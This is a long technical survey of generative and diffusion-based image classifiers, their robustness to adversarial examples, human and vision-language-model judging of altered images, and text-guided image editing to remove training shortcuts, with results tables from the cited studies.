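Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, explain why a good model of images can be a poor classifier. A model that gives an image probability p needs −log₂ p bits to describe it, so training a model to make real images probable also trains it to describe them briefly. The cost of describing an image and its label has two parts:

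−log₂ p(x, y) = −log₂ p(x) − log₂ p(y | x)

A model that ignores the label and guesses evenly among ten classes uses log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, for the second part. The CIFAR-10 models use about 3.5 bits for each of the 3,072 values in an image, or nearly 11,000 bits. Predicting the label perfectly would therefore save about 0.03% of the total. The MNIST models use only about 1,100 bits per image, so the label's share is about ten times as large.

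Training therefore does little to make the model learn the classes. A network trained only to produce short descriptions classified 56.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Adding a separate reward for correct classification raised this to 83.2% but lengthened the descriptions by 0.07 bits per value, or about 215 bits per image, so the better classifier scored worse on the original training objective.

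When each class has its own model, as in ABS, the background can also determine the answer directly. In an invented example, a handwritten 3 appears in front of a photograph of a street. The table gives the number of bits two of the class models need to describe the picture.

| Part of the picture | Model of 3s | Model of 8s |
|---|---|---|
| Pen strokes | 1,100 | 1,107 |
| Street | 3,600 | 3,582 |
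| Total | 4,700 | 4,689 |

On the strokes alone, the 3 is ahead by 7 bits, which would make it 2⁷ = 128 times as probable as the 8. But the model of 8s happens to describe this street in 18 fewer bits, a difference of half a percent. Overall, the 8 is ahead by 11 bits, so the classifier rates it 2¹¹ = 2,048 times as probable as the 3. If both models described streets in the same way, the background terms would cancel and only the strokes would affect the answer.

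Fetaya and colleagues tested the effect of backgrounds by replacing the black behind MNIST digits with grey CIFAR-10 photographs, blurred to different degrees. They used one network for all ten digits and kept the reward for correct classification.

| Images | Accuracy | Bits per value |
|---|---|---|
| Plain MNIST | 99% | 1.10 |
| Heavily blurred backgrounds | 99% | 1.67 |
| Slightly blurred backgrounds | 99% | 3.30 |
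| Sharp backgrounds | 98% | 4.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 3.53 |

The network could still classify the digits, but it could no longer detect when an image showed no clear digit. The researchers tested this by gradually blending one image into another of a different class. For plain digits, the blends were much less probable than real images, so the model could reject them. With sharp backgrounds, as with CIFAR-10, the blends were on average slightly more probable than the real images.

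Fetaya and colleagues exploited this with an attack that starts from a real image of another class and moves towards the original, avoiding any image the model would reject. It fooled the CIFAR-10 model every time within an ℓ2 distance of 0.13, but never succeeded on plain MNIST, even within a distance of 1.5.

They also prove that even a nearly perfect model of the data can be easy to fool. In their construction, almost all of class A lies in a thin shell around a high-dimensional ball. The ball contains a few members of A and even fewer of class B. The model spreads A evenly over the shell and the ball. This is a tiny error by the usual measures, because almost all the volume is in the shell. In 1,000 dimensions, a shell that adds 10% to the radius leaves the ball with less than 10⁻⁴¹ of the total volume. But the model gives A too little probability inside the ball, so it classifies points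 there as B. An attacker can therefore change the answer for almost any A by moving it a short way inwards. The model also assigns the altered point a higher probability than the original, so a test for improbable inputs won't detect it.

### Denoising error as a class score

From about 2023, researchers revived the idea using diffusion models. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) turn a diffusion model that accepts a class name into a classifier.

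1. Add random noise of known strength to the image.
2. Give the network the noisy image and one class name, and let it predict the noise. Do this for every class.
3. Measure the squared error of each prediction.
4. Repeat at many noise levels and return the class with the lowest average error.

If noise has hidden a cat's ears, the network should separate the noise from the picture better with the word "cat" than with the word "truck". Write e for the noise, ê for the prediction, x_t for the image at noise level t and w_t for the weight of that level. The score and the resulting class probability are

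D_y(x) = E[ w_t · ‖ê(x_t, t, y) − e‖² ]

p(y | x) = exp(−D_y) / Σ_c exp(−D_c)

The second formula is Bayes' theorem for equally common classes, with −D_y approximating log p(x | y). Because the same network handles every class, its errors on the background should be similar whichever class name it receives, so much of the background term should cancel.

The imbalance between image and label can still reduce accuracy. To save time, Chen and colleagues changed the network's last layer so that it predicted the noise for all ten classes at once. The new network generated pictures as well as the old one did and had almost the same training error, but it classified only 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its noise predictions barely differed between classes. Training it to copy the old network's separate prediction for each class solved the problem.

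### Robust accuracy and its cost

The plain diffusion classifier was much more robust than earlier generative classifiers but less robust than adversarially trained networks under ℓ∞ attacks. Chen and colleagues therefore added a clean-up step before classification, which changes each pixel by up to 8/255 to make the whole image easier to denoise, without using a class name. The table gives their results on 512 CIFAR-10 test images. "Bending" attacks slightly distort shapes, and the times are for one graphics processor.

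| Classifier | Unaltered | ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | ℓ2 limit 0.5 | Bending | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% | 0.01 |
| JEM, an earlier generative classifier | 92.90% | 8.20% | 26.37% | 0.05% | 0.01 |
| SBGC, an earlier generative classifier | 95.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 15.78 |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% | 9.76 |
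| Diffusion classifier with clean-up, all classes at once | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% | 1.43 |

The most interesting result is the diffusion classifier's resistance to a broad range of attacks, because it did not train on any of them. But the bending attack did not lower the plain classifier's accuracy at all, so the attack may work poorly against this kind of model. With 512 images, each score also has a margin of error of several points. The 75.67% is close to the 75.28% that Bunzel reports for the best adversarially trained network in 2026, and that network is far faster.

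On full-size photographs in nine broad classes, the method reached 58.40% accuracy at a limit of 4/255, compared with 56.64% for the best adversarially trained network. The test used only 256 images, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The computation grows with the number of classes unless the network handles them all at once. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) describes a shortcut for a classifier built on Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text. It scores all ten CIFAR-10 labels at 50 noise levels, drops the five worst and scores the rest at 500 levels, which still takes about 3,000 passes through the network for one small image.

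### Whether the gains survive stronger attacks

The clean-up step makes the classifier hard to test, since an attacker has to work out how each pixel affects the clean-up as well as the answer. Chen and colleagues mostly used an attack that treats the clean-up as if it left the image unchanged. When they shortened the clean-up from five steps to one, they could also run the exact attack, and the two gave almost the same robust accuracy, 69.53% and 69.92%. They didn't have enough memory to run the exact attack on the five-step version. An attack that also tried to make the altered image easy to denoise was no more effective.

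Similar defences have done badly under later attacks. *Diffusion purification* removes noise from an image with a diffusion model before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Chen and colleagues lowered the robust accuracy of one such defence from 71.29% to 44.53%. *TARO* (2026) reports that a newer attack, DiffBreak, reduced two standard versions of diffusion purification to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. DiffBreak makes smooth, large-scale changes guided by measures such as LPIPS instead of a pixel limit, so these results aren't comparable with those at 8/255. It also targets a different kind of classifier. But more than half of the diffusion classifier's 75.67% comes from its own clean-up step, so it needs to be tested against attacks of this type.

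Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, prove that a diffusion classifier's output changes only gradually with the image, so small enough changes cannot alter its answer. For the plain version, this guarantee holds within an ℓ2 radius that averages 0.156 and cannot exceed 0.39. They obtained larger radii by adapting the classifier to noisy images and applying randomized smoothing, which certified 70.7% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5 and 54.5% at 0.75. These guarantees don't cover every change within the 8/255 limit, which allows ℓ2 changes of up to about 1.7.

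Bartoldson and colleagues showed that some of the errors counted at 8/255 may also be correct answers, because the attack changed what the picture shows.

### Diffusion models as pretraining

An approach that takes less compute is to train a small classifier on a trained diffusion model's internal activations. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, 2025) did this with diffusion models trained without class labels. They kept the models fixed and trained only a final layer, without adversarial training.

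Yagoda and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results are hard to trust. A classifier with a simple final layer scored 49% under a standard stepwise attack but only 5% under AutoAttack. One with a more complex final layer scored 44% under the APGD attack and 56% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes APGD and counts the classifier as wrong on an image if any of its attacks succeeds, so the score under AutoAttack should not be higher if the tests are run correctly. The classifiers add random noise to their inputs, which may have weakened the attacks. Yagoda and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers are still less accurate and less robust than the best adversarially trained networks.

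*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) combines the two approaches. It trains a classifier adversarially, adding images generated by diffusion models and using a diffusion model's activations as an extra training signal. This improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the trained classifier runs as fast as an ordinary one. According to the paper, the competitive models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, all rely on adversarial training. The pixel-distance limit therefore remains part of the method.

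### Shortcuts in the training data

A classifier can also fail without an attacker, by relying on a shortcut, which is a clue that happens to accompany the label. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested whether generative classifiers are less prone to this. They trained diffusion classifiers and ordinary networks from scratch on four image collections that contain shortcuts. The table gives accuracy on the groups or sources where the shortcut misleads, and "best remedy" is the best of three methods for countering shortcuts.

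| Collection | Task and misleading clue | Ordinary training | Best remedy | Diffusion classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land or water bird, with a usually matching background | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | Blond hair, rare among the men pictured | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | Tissue slides from a new hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | Satellite images from other regions and later years | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |

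The diffusion classifier did best on all four, although its lead on CelebA is only half a point. It didn't require anyone to identify the misleading clue first, whereas editing images to remove the clue does.

Li, Kumar and Pathak attribute the result to the training signal. Once an ordinary network can use the background to label most birds correctly, those images contribute little more to its training. A generative model has to account for the whole picture, so it must also learn the bird. They found support for this in a fifth collection, made up of online comments, where the training signal from the majority group quickly faded for an ordinary classifier but not for a generative one. The diffusion classifier also had about 15 times as many adjustable weights as the smallest ordinary network, but larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds.

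So modelling the whole image helps here, even though it caused the problems that Fetaya and colleagues found. The benefit depends on how the classifier weighs the features it has learned. Li, Kumar and Pathak studied this with a simple task in which one number reliably gives the label, another matches it 90% of the time, and about a thousand others are noise. With only 16 examples, a simple generative method gave almost no weight to the less reliable number, while an ordinary method needed thousands of examples to stop relying on it. When they made the reliable number four times as variable, the generative method did worse than the ordinary one.

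The generative method therefore gives more weight to features that vary little within a class, which may not be the ones people consider relevant. If every bicycle in a collection stands on tarmac, a generative classifier may rely on the tarmac as well as the bicycle.

### How closely the invariances match human ones

*Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) compared three text-to-image models with people. Each model classified images by scoring the prompt "A bad photo of a" followed by each class name. The test had 17 sets of unusual images, such as sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs, with answers from 90 people.

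One set of images combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a dog with the texture of clocks. Among answers that match either the shape or the texture, *shape bias* is the share that match the shape. People average 96%. *Error consistency* measures how often a model and a person get the same images wrong. It is 0 if their errors overlap only as much as chance would predict, and 1 if they overlap completely.

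| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen, a diffusion model | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| ViT-22B, a very large ordinary classifier | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, trained and tested with diffusion noise | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

Imagen's errors were more like people's than any other tested model's, but people still agreed with one another much more than with Imagen. Shape bias alone is a poor sign of human-like vision. Adding noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 raised its shape bias from 21% to 78% without any model of the classes, but made its errors less like people's. Noise hides fine texture before outlines, which may explain much of the diffusion models' preference for shape.

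A designer's choices can also affect which changes the classifier ignores. Imagen did much worse than people on images that keep only fine detail. Jaini and colleagues suggest that the cause is how their scoring formula weights each noise level, so a different formula might make the same model respond to different features.

All three generative classifiers were also considerably worse than people at recognising rotated objects. The text-to-image models struggled to draw an upside-down dog when asked for one. Their training pictures probably contain few such dogs, so turning a photograph of a dog upside down lowers its score for "dog", even though a person would still give it that label.

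## Generated images without distance limits: asking people whether the label survived

Pixel limits, hand-written lists and generators are all ways to predict which images people would give the same label. A tester can also ask a panel of people to label the images. Any image whose label the panel agrees on is then a fair test of a classifier, however it was made.

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) defines an *unrestricted adversarial example* as any image x that has a true label and that the classifier gets wrong, so that f(x) ≠ O(x). The definition mentions no original image, so there is no distance to limit. The distinction between sensitivity errors and invariance errors doesn't apply either, because both compare an altered image with its original.

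### Searching a generator for mistakes

Song and colleagues look for such images with a GAN whose generator g(z, y) takes a class y as well as a latent code z. A second network, the auxiliary classifier c, learns alongside the generator to recognise the classes. To make a 3 that f reads as an 8, the search starts from a random code z⁰ with m numbers and adjusts z to minimise

−log f(8 | g(z, 3)) + λ₁ · (1/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ · log c(3 | g(z, 3))

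The first term falls as f becomes more confident that the picture shows an 8. The second penalises any number in the code that moves more than ε from its starting value. Without this penalty, every search might end at the same picture. The third term falls as the auxiliary classifier becomes more confident that the picture shows a 3. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the last two terms.

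None of this guarantees that a picture shows a 3, so Song and colleagues showed each picture to five online workers, who could choose a label or "N/A", and took the majority vote. On ordinary MNIST digits, the vote matched the official label 99.6% of the time. The researchers used MNIST, photographs of house numbers, and CelebA faces sorted into female and male. They avoided CIFAR-10 because its labels are more ambiguous.

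| Classifier under attack | Pictures with the intended label, according to workers |
|---|---|
| MNIST, first certified classifier | 86.6% |
| MNIST, second certified classifier | 88.8% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 85.2% |
| House numbers, adversarial training | 84.2% |
| Faces, adversarial training | 91.1% |

Without the workers, 9% to 16% of the pictures would have been wrongly accepted, even though the search had used the auxiliary classifier. *AT-GAN* (2019) also notes that an image can pass this classifier without being realistic. Results varied widely by digit. Against the two certified classifiers, workers confirmed over 96% of the 8s but only 48% and 57% of the 1s.

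As with pixel attacks, the share of false accepts would rise against a better classifier. Against a perfect one it would reach 100%.

The pictures whose labels workers confirmed mostly fooled only the classifier they were made for. Five other MNIST classifiers labelled between 77.1% and 95.1% of them correctly. According to *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019), adversarial training quickly defends against this attack because the generator stays fixed while the classifier learns. The same defence fails against the paper's own method, which retrains the generator against the classifier.

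### Bird or bicycle

Brown and colleagues planned to let attackers submit any image. Defenders would publish a classifier that outputs "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", together with its code. Attackers could send up to ten images a day, and at least three people would judge each one. A single image that every judge called a bicycle and the classifier labelled a bird would break the defence. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize money.

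These rules penalize a classifier as much for missing a semantic change as for reacting to a nuisance change. If an attacker alters an image of a bicycle until everyone sees a bird, and the classifier still answers "bicycle", the attacker wins.

The rules keep out doubtful images partly through the choice of classes. Birds and bicycles are so different that most pictures between the two are clearly neither, whereas ImageNet's frying pans and woks are not so clearly separated. Judges may also answer "definitely yes" only if they are confident that no other judge would say no, and one doubt is enough to reject the image. The bird or bicycle must fill at least half of the picture, with no part hidden or outside the frame. Toys, drawings and sculptures don't qualify, but photorealistic computer renderings do.

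This makes the labels reliable but excludes many ordinary photographs, such as those with a twig across a bird's wing or a parked car in front of a bicycle's wheel. A classifier could win the contest and still fail on such photographs.

Allowing defences to abstain weakens the test further. A defence must classify 80% of a set of ordinary photographs correctly, but it may abstain on any image an attacker submits. A classifier that abstained on every dimly lit bird could therefore win without learning that dim light doesn't change the label.

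An image can blend even a bird and a bicycle. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) shows photographs of bicycles that an attack had given obvious features of birds, and a robust network still labelled them "bicycle". Judges would probably reject many such pictures as ambiguous, so the contest would ignore the classifier's answers on them.

The organisers began with a warm-up that used three fixed attacks: small ℓ∞ changes, small ℓ2 changes, and rotations with shifts. On Brown and colleagues' leaderboard, an ordinary network scored 1.6% under the ℓ∞ attack, and a December 2019 entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato scored 100% under all three. Each classifier was allowed to skip a fifth of the images. The scores are weak evidence of robustness, because Brown and colleagues had built a trivial defence that stopped both pixel attacks. It added random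 noise to the image and rounded the classifier's output to 0 or 1, which removed the signal the attacks needed to find errors.

Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a copy of the project page in an index of open-source software, includes a status note from April 2020, when the organisers were checking the winning entry and preparing to launch the full contest. The code last changed in September 2020, and the full contest appears never to have opened. The warm-up used only altered photographs with known labels, so it did not test the plan to have people judge arbitrary images.

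### A contest that did use judges

Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, describe a contest in which people judged the final round. Teams altered 5,000 ImageNet photographs to fool classifiers they could not inspect. For each image that fooled the classifier, five people compared the altered version with the original and made two separate judgements. A majority vote decided whether the image still meant the same thing, and an average of ratings from 1 to 5 gave its quality. Each image then earned

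(1 if the meaning survived, 0 if not) × quality / 5.

An image that had lost its label therefore scored zero, however good it looked. The final totals combine the two judgements, so they don't show how many labels survived. The winning team scored 2,210 out of a possible 5,000. Its successful images averaged 2.85 out of 5, counting a zero for each one whose meaning had changed. The average would be about the same if every label had survived and the quality was middling, or if 29% of the labels had been lost and the other images averaged 4.

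The earlier rounds used an automatic score that combined the attack's success rate with two network-based measures of image similarity, and the judges ranked the teams differently. The team that finished second had scored only 42.4 points in the first round, while the rest of the final top five had scored between 71 and 88. Teams could change their methods between rounds, so the use of judges may not explain the whole difference.

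The winning method, described in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2022), still used a distance limit. It set a separate ℓ∞ limit for each photograph, from 4 to 64 brightness levels out of 255, using the smallest that seemed sufficient. When people judge the result, setting the limit for each image apparently works better than using one limit for the whole collection.

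### SCOOTER: whether people notice the change

Many later attacks recolour a photograph or redraw it with a diffusion model, and their designers often say that people cannot see the change. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested this with a much larger group of raters. They start from a photograph x with exactly one correct label, which the classifier f gets right. An altered version x′, made without a pixel-distance limit, must meet three conditions to count as an unrestricted adversarial example:

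1. *Semantic preservation*: the label that people most often give x′ is the one they most often give x.
2. *Attack success*: f gives x′ a different label.
3. *Imperceptibility*: people's average rating of how modified x′ looks is within Δ of their average rating for unaltered photographs.

This definition is narrower than Song and colleagues' because it excludes pictures generated from scratch. The first condition is fairly lenient, since a photograph can meet it even if the share of people who name the right object falls from 95% to 30%, as long as no other label gets a larger share. The formula includes only the task's own labels, so it leaves out people who would answer "none of these".

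Fazlija and colleagues used 2,966 ImageNet photographs and attacked a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at a limit of 4/255. They collected 34,600 ratings from 346 people recruited online. Each person rated 50 unaltered and 50 altered images, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

The researchers used an *equivalence test* because a small study might find no difference between the two groups of images even if people can tell them apart. The test starts by assuming that the average ratings differ by more than Δ, here 0.2 points, and an attack passes only if the data contradict that assumption.

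| Attack | How it alters the photograph | Fooled the classifier | Rating, altered | Rating, unaltered | GPT-4o rated as modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Shifts all colours | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 89.1% |
| cAdv | Recolours some regions | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 90.2% |
| NCF | Recolours each region from a library of natural colours | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion model | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 88.7% |
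| AdvPP | Diffusion model | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 29.5% |
| ACA | Diffusion model | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 61.4% |

No attack passed. AdvPP came closest, but its gap of 1.1 points is more than five times the permitted 0.2, and it rarely fooled the classifier. A seventh attack, a variant of Liu, Zhang and Zhang's method that alters colour and texture, had a gap of 1.0 and succeeded on only 3.6% of the photographs.

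The design made it hard for an attack to go unnoticed. Fooling a robust classifier takes larger changes than fooling an ordinary one. The raters also knew they were looking for alterations, and half of the images had them. People who only glanced at the images would probably notice fewer changes, but the results still contradict the claim that these attacks are invisible.

Automatic measures of image quality were a poor substitute for the raters. A ranking that combined eight such measures put NCF first, although the raters found its images the most obviously modified.

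### Looking unmodified and keeping the label

SCOOTER's raters judged only how modified each image looked, not what it showed, so their 34,600 ratings test the third condition but not the first.

Looking unmodified and keeping the original label are separate tests, and an image can pass one and fail the other. Under the study's instructions, raters should count a greyscale photograph as modified, but a bird in greyscale is still a bird. If someone seamlessly replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, the picture may look unmodified, but its label has changed. An attacker who has to get past a human guard needs an image that passes both tests, but only the label matters for deciding which changes a classifier should ignore.

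Song and colleagues tested separately whether the generated digits looked real and whether they kept their label. To test realism, they paired each generated digit with a real one and asked workers which was synthetic. Workers picked the generated digit 76.8% of the time for one certified classifier and 78.2% for the other, where guessing would give 50%. Nearly nine in ten of the generated digits had still kept their label.

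The missing label check matters most for ACA. Fazlija and colleagues say ACA produces entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, usually with the main object drawn abstractly. Four classifiers that ACA had not attacked labelled about 99% of the original photographs correctly, but only 27% to 36% of ACA's images. Fazlija and colleagues take this as a sign of a strong attack. It could also mean that many of the images no longer show the labelled object, in which case the classifiers were right to change their answers. On the digits that Song and colleagues' workers had confirmed, other classifiers were right at least 77% of the time, though this comparison is only suggestive because digits are easier to classify than ImageNet photographs. Asking raters to name the object in ACA's images would settle the question.

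### What a panel's answer depends on

A panel comes closer to the labelling oracle than any distance or generator, but its answer depends on the tester's choices, such as how many people must agree. Suppose each person independently gives an image its intended label with probability 0.9. Song and colleagues' rule, which requires a majority of five people, would then confirm the label 99% of the time. The bird-or-bicycle contest's rule, which requires all three people to agree, would confirm it only 73% of the time.

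Showing the original beside the altered version probably makes people more lenient, because they already know what to look for. The judges in the ImageNet contest saw both versions. Viewing time also matters, because some attacked images mislead only people who have to hurry. SCOOTER's participants took as long as they liked, an average of 6.8 seconds per image.

The question can be vague. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, generate misleading pictures from a written description, with no original photograph. They note that it is hard to say exactly which pictures fit a description and which of the classifier's answers count as wrong. They use a taxonomy of labels to make the boundary clearer. They also keep each picture within an ℓ2 distance of the one the generator would have drawn without the attack,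 so a distance limit again helps preserve the meaning.

People are also far too slow to check every image generated during adversarial training. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a run that makes 100 passes through them and alters each image once per pass produces 5 million new images. At five judgements per image and 6.8 seconds per judgement, labelling them would take about 47,000 hours and, at the £9 an hour that SCOOTER paid, cost around £425,000. Anyone who trains on generated images therefore has to accept the intended labels unchecked or check only a small sample.

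### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model accepts pictures and text together, so it can answer the questions a tester would ask a human panel. It can judge every image under the same instructions, and it is cheap. Fazlija and colleagues estimate that a SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack, while having OpenAI's GPT-4o rate all 2,966 images would cost about $4.90.

Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o instructions based on those for the human raters. It rated 96% of the unaltered photographs as real and flagged most of the images from four of the six attacks. It was much less reliable on ACA, and it missed about 70% of AdvPP's images, which people on average rated as modified. They recommend GPT-4o only as a first screen.

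Those results concern whether an image looks modified. The CIFAR-10 study by Bartoldson and colleagues, which included GPT-4 as a rater, offers some evidence on labels. Its accuracy estimates imply that GPT-4 gave the original label for about 44% of the misclassified images, compared with 64% for the three people. GPT-4 apparently stopped recognizing the object sooner than people did. But these averages don't show how often GPT-4 and a person agreed on the same image. Both models are old, and newer ones may do much better. A direct test would be to ask people and a current model to name the object in the same altered images, then count how often they agree on whether the label survived.

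High agreement on a fixed set of images would still not make a model safe to use inside a search. Song and colleagues used their auxiliary classifier this way, and the search found many images that people rejected even though the classifier accepted them. A modern vision-language model would be harder to fool, but a search that selects images the model accepts would still favour ones it wrongly accepts.

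## Backgrounds and watermarks: editing photographs by text instruction

An image editor that follows written instructions can make a harmless change without a formula or a collection of example photographs. When a designer types "put the bird on land", the editor redraws the water behind the bird as grass. The usual pipeline has four steps.

1. A language model proposes a change that should leave the label alone, such as a new background.
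2. An image editor applies the change to a photograph.
3. A *validator*, often a vision-language model, checks that the object is still intact.
4. A tester compares the classifier's answers on the two images, or a designer trains the classifier to give the old label to the new image.

Each of the first three steps can go wrong. The language model may propose a semantic change, or the editor may redraw the bird along with the water. If the validator misses either mistake, the result is a false accept. The editor may also change nothing, which leaves the label correct but doesn't increase coverage.

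### Rewriting the caption

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early version of this pipeline to test ImageNet classifiers. A captioning model describes the photograph, such as "a hockey puck on a wooden table". A language model then rewrites one part of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the type of picture. Stable Diffusion redraws the photograph to match the new caption, reusing some of its internal patterns from the original to keep the rest of the picture similar.

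Two automatic filters replace a vision-language validator. The first discards a rewrite if the changed words are close in meaning to the label. The second uses CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text, to discard images whose visible change does not fit the change in the caption.

Prabhu and colleagues tested four models on 15 ImageNet classes that classifiers often recognise by their surroundings.

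| Test images | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 79.86% | 85.42% | 85.42% | 56.25% |
| Redrawn with the same caption | 79.86% | 85.42% | 85.24% | 55.90% |
| One random word replaced | 78.81% | 81.91% | 85.79% | 50.13% |
| One targeted change | 74.01% | 79.00% | 81.18% | 48.27% |

Redrawing a photograph without editing it hardly affects accuracy, so the drop in the last row comes from the edits. New backgrounds changed the classifiers' confidence most. In one error, ResNet-50 recognised a dog sled behind huskies but not behind schnauzers.

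Some of the drop may come from edits that changed the correct label, in which case the classifier was right to change its answer. Fifteen people reviewed 50 of the edited images and judged the original label still plausible in 95% of cases overall and 93% for new backgrounds. If the original label no longer fit 5% of all the edited images, and ResNet-50 would otherwise have classified four fifths of those correctly, they could explain about 4 of the 5.8 points it lost. The sample is too small to establish the true share.

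The word filter cannot catch every semantic change. One of the 15 classes is "space bar", and a rewrite that turned a typewriter into a stapler passed the filter. "Typewriter" is not the label, but removing the typewriter also removes its space bar.

### Covering one shortcut at a time

Once such tests reveal a shortcut, a designer can train on images edited so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) studied what happens when the edits randomise only some of the shortcuts (the *covered* ones) and the validator makes mistakes.

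Alavi's mathematical model reduces an image to a few clues, each of which points to one of two classes. The core clue, such as the bird itself, points to the right class with probability p. A shortcut such as the background does so with probability ρ in the training images. The clues are independent of one another once the label is known. With unlimited data, a logistic regression, which is a simple linear classifier, learns to weight each clue by its log-odds:

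λ(u) = ln( u / (1 − u) )

A clue that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of ln 9, or about 2.2. A covered shortcut is right only half the time, so it has a weight of 0 and no influence. The classifier answers correctly if the clues pointing to the right class have a greater total weight than the others.

One of Alavi's examples has a core clue that is right 80% of the time and three shortcuts that are right 95%, 88% and 60% of the time. The weights, in the same order, are 1.39, 2.94, 1.99 and 0.41. The totals below are for images in which the core clue is right.

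| Covered shortcuts | Only the 88% shortcut misleads | All three shortcuts mislead |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2.74 | −3.96 |
| The 95% shortcut | −0.20 | −1.01 |
| The 95% and 88% shortcuts | +1.79 | +0.98 |

Before any edits, the 95% shortcut outweighs the misleading one in the middle column's images. Covering the 95% shortcut causes the classifier to start getting these images wrong. Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect, because suppressing one shortcut makes the classifier rely more on another.

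The worst group contains the images where every uncovered shortcut misleads. Its total is λ(p) − R, where R is the sum of the uncovered shortcuts' log-odds. Covering one more shortcut removes a term from R, so the total can only rise. The classifier gets every group right once the core clue outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined, which can happen before every shortcut is covered.

Alavi found the same pattern in photographs. The program cut out pictures of birds and pasted them onto land or water scenes that matched the type of bird 95% of the time. It also added a faint watermark to some images, and its presence or absence matched the type of bird 90% of the time. Ordinary training gave 98.9% accuracy on test images like the training images, but only 66.5% on the worst group, where neither the background nor the watermark matched the bird.

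Covering only the background raised worst-group accuracy to 93.4% but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Covering only the watermark raised worst-group accuracy to 85.8% but lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Covering both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

The losses can be much larger when there are more shortcuts. In an experiment with cats, dogs and eight artificial clues, such as coloured patches and borders, Alavi covered four of the clues. On images where the only misleading clues were some of the other four, average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. A designer who tested only the four covered clues would miss this loss.

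### How many false accepts training can tolerate

In this model, a false accept reverses the core clue but keeps the old label. If a fraction δ of the training images are false accepts, the core clue agrees with the label with probability

p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ = p − δ(2p − 1).

The worst group stays correct while the core clue's log-odds exceed R. Let σ(R) = 1/(1 + e^(−R)), which turns log-odds back into a probability. The condition is then p − δ(2p − 1) > σ(R), and solving for δ gives the largest tolerable rate:

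δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1)

For a core clue that is right 95% of the time, the formula gives these limits.

| Uncovered shortcuts | σ(R) | Tolerance δ* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One, right 80% of the time | 0.80 | 0.167 |
| One, right 90% of the time | 0.90 | 0.056 |
| Two, each right 80% of the time | 0.94 | 0.010 |
| Two, each right 90% of the time | 0.99 | None |

In the last case, the worst group fails even with a perfect validator. The tolerance for validator error grows as more shortcuts are covered, because a weakened core clue matters less when fewer shortcuts compete with it. A designer who knows one shortcut remains uncovered therefore needs a much more accurate validator.

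Alavi tested this on the birds by pasting in a bird of the other type and keeping the old label. With only backgrounds covered, 5% false accepts cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%, below the 66.5% of a classifier trained without any edits. The classifier also responded much less to the bird. When a test image showed a bird of the other type but kept the old clues, its answer matched the new bird 18% of the time, down from 90%. Its other answers on these images were mostly invariance errors.

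The formula had predicted that this classifier would tolerate 10% false accepts. Alavi traced the failure to the mix of classes. Waterbirds are only 21% of the images, so the classifier starts with a bias towards "landbird", which adds about 1.3 to R for waterbirds. The corrected tolerance is 3% with the watermark uncovered and 21% with both shortcuts covered. Both figures match the points where accuracy collapsed, but Alavi derived the correction after seeing the results. The experiment with cats and dogs showed no sharp threshold. With all four of its shortcuts covered, worst-group accuracy fell gradually from 73.3% with no false accepts to 54.7% with 30%.

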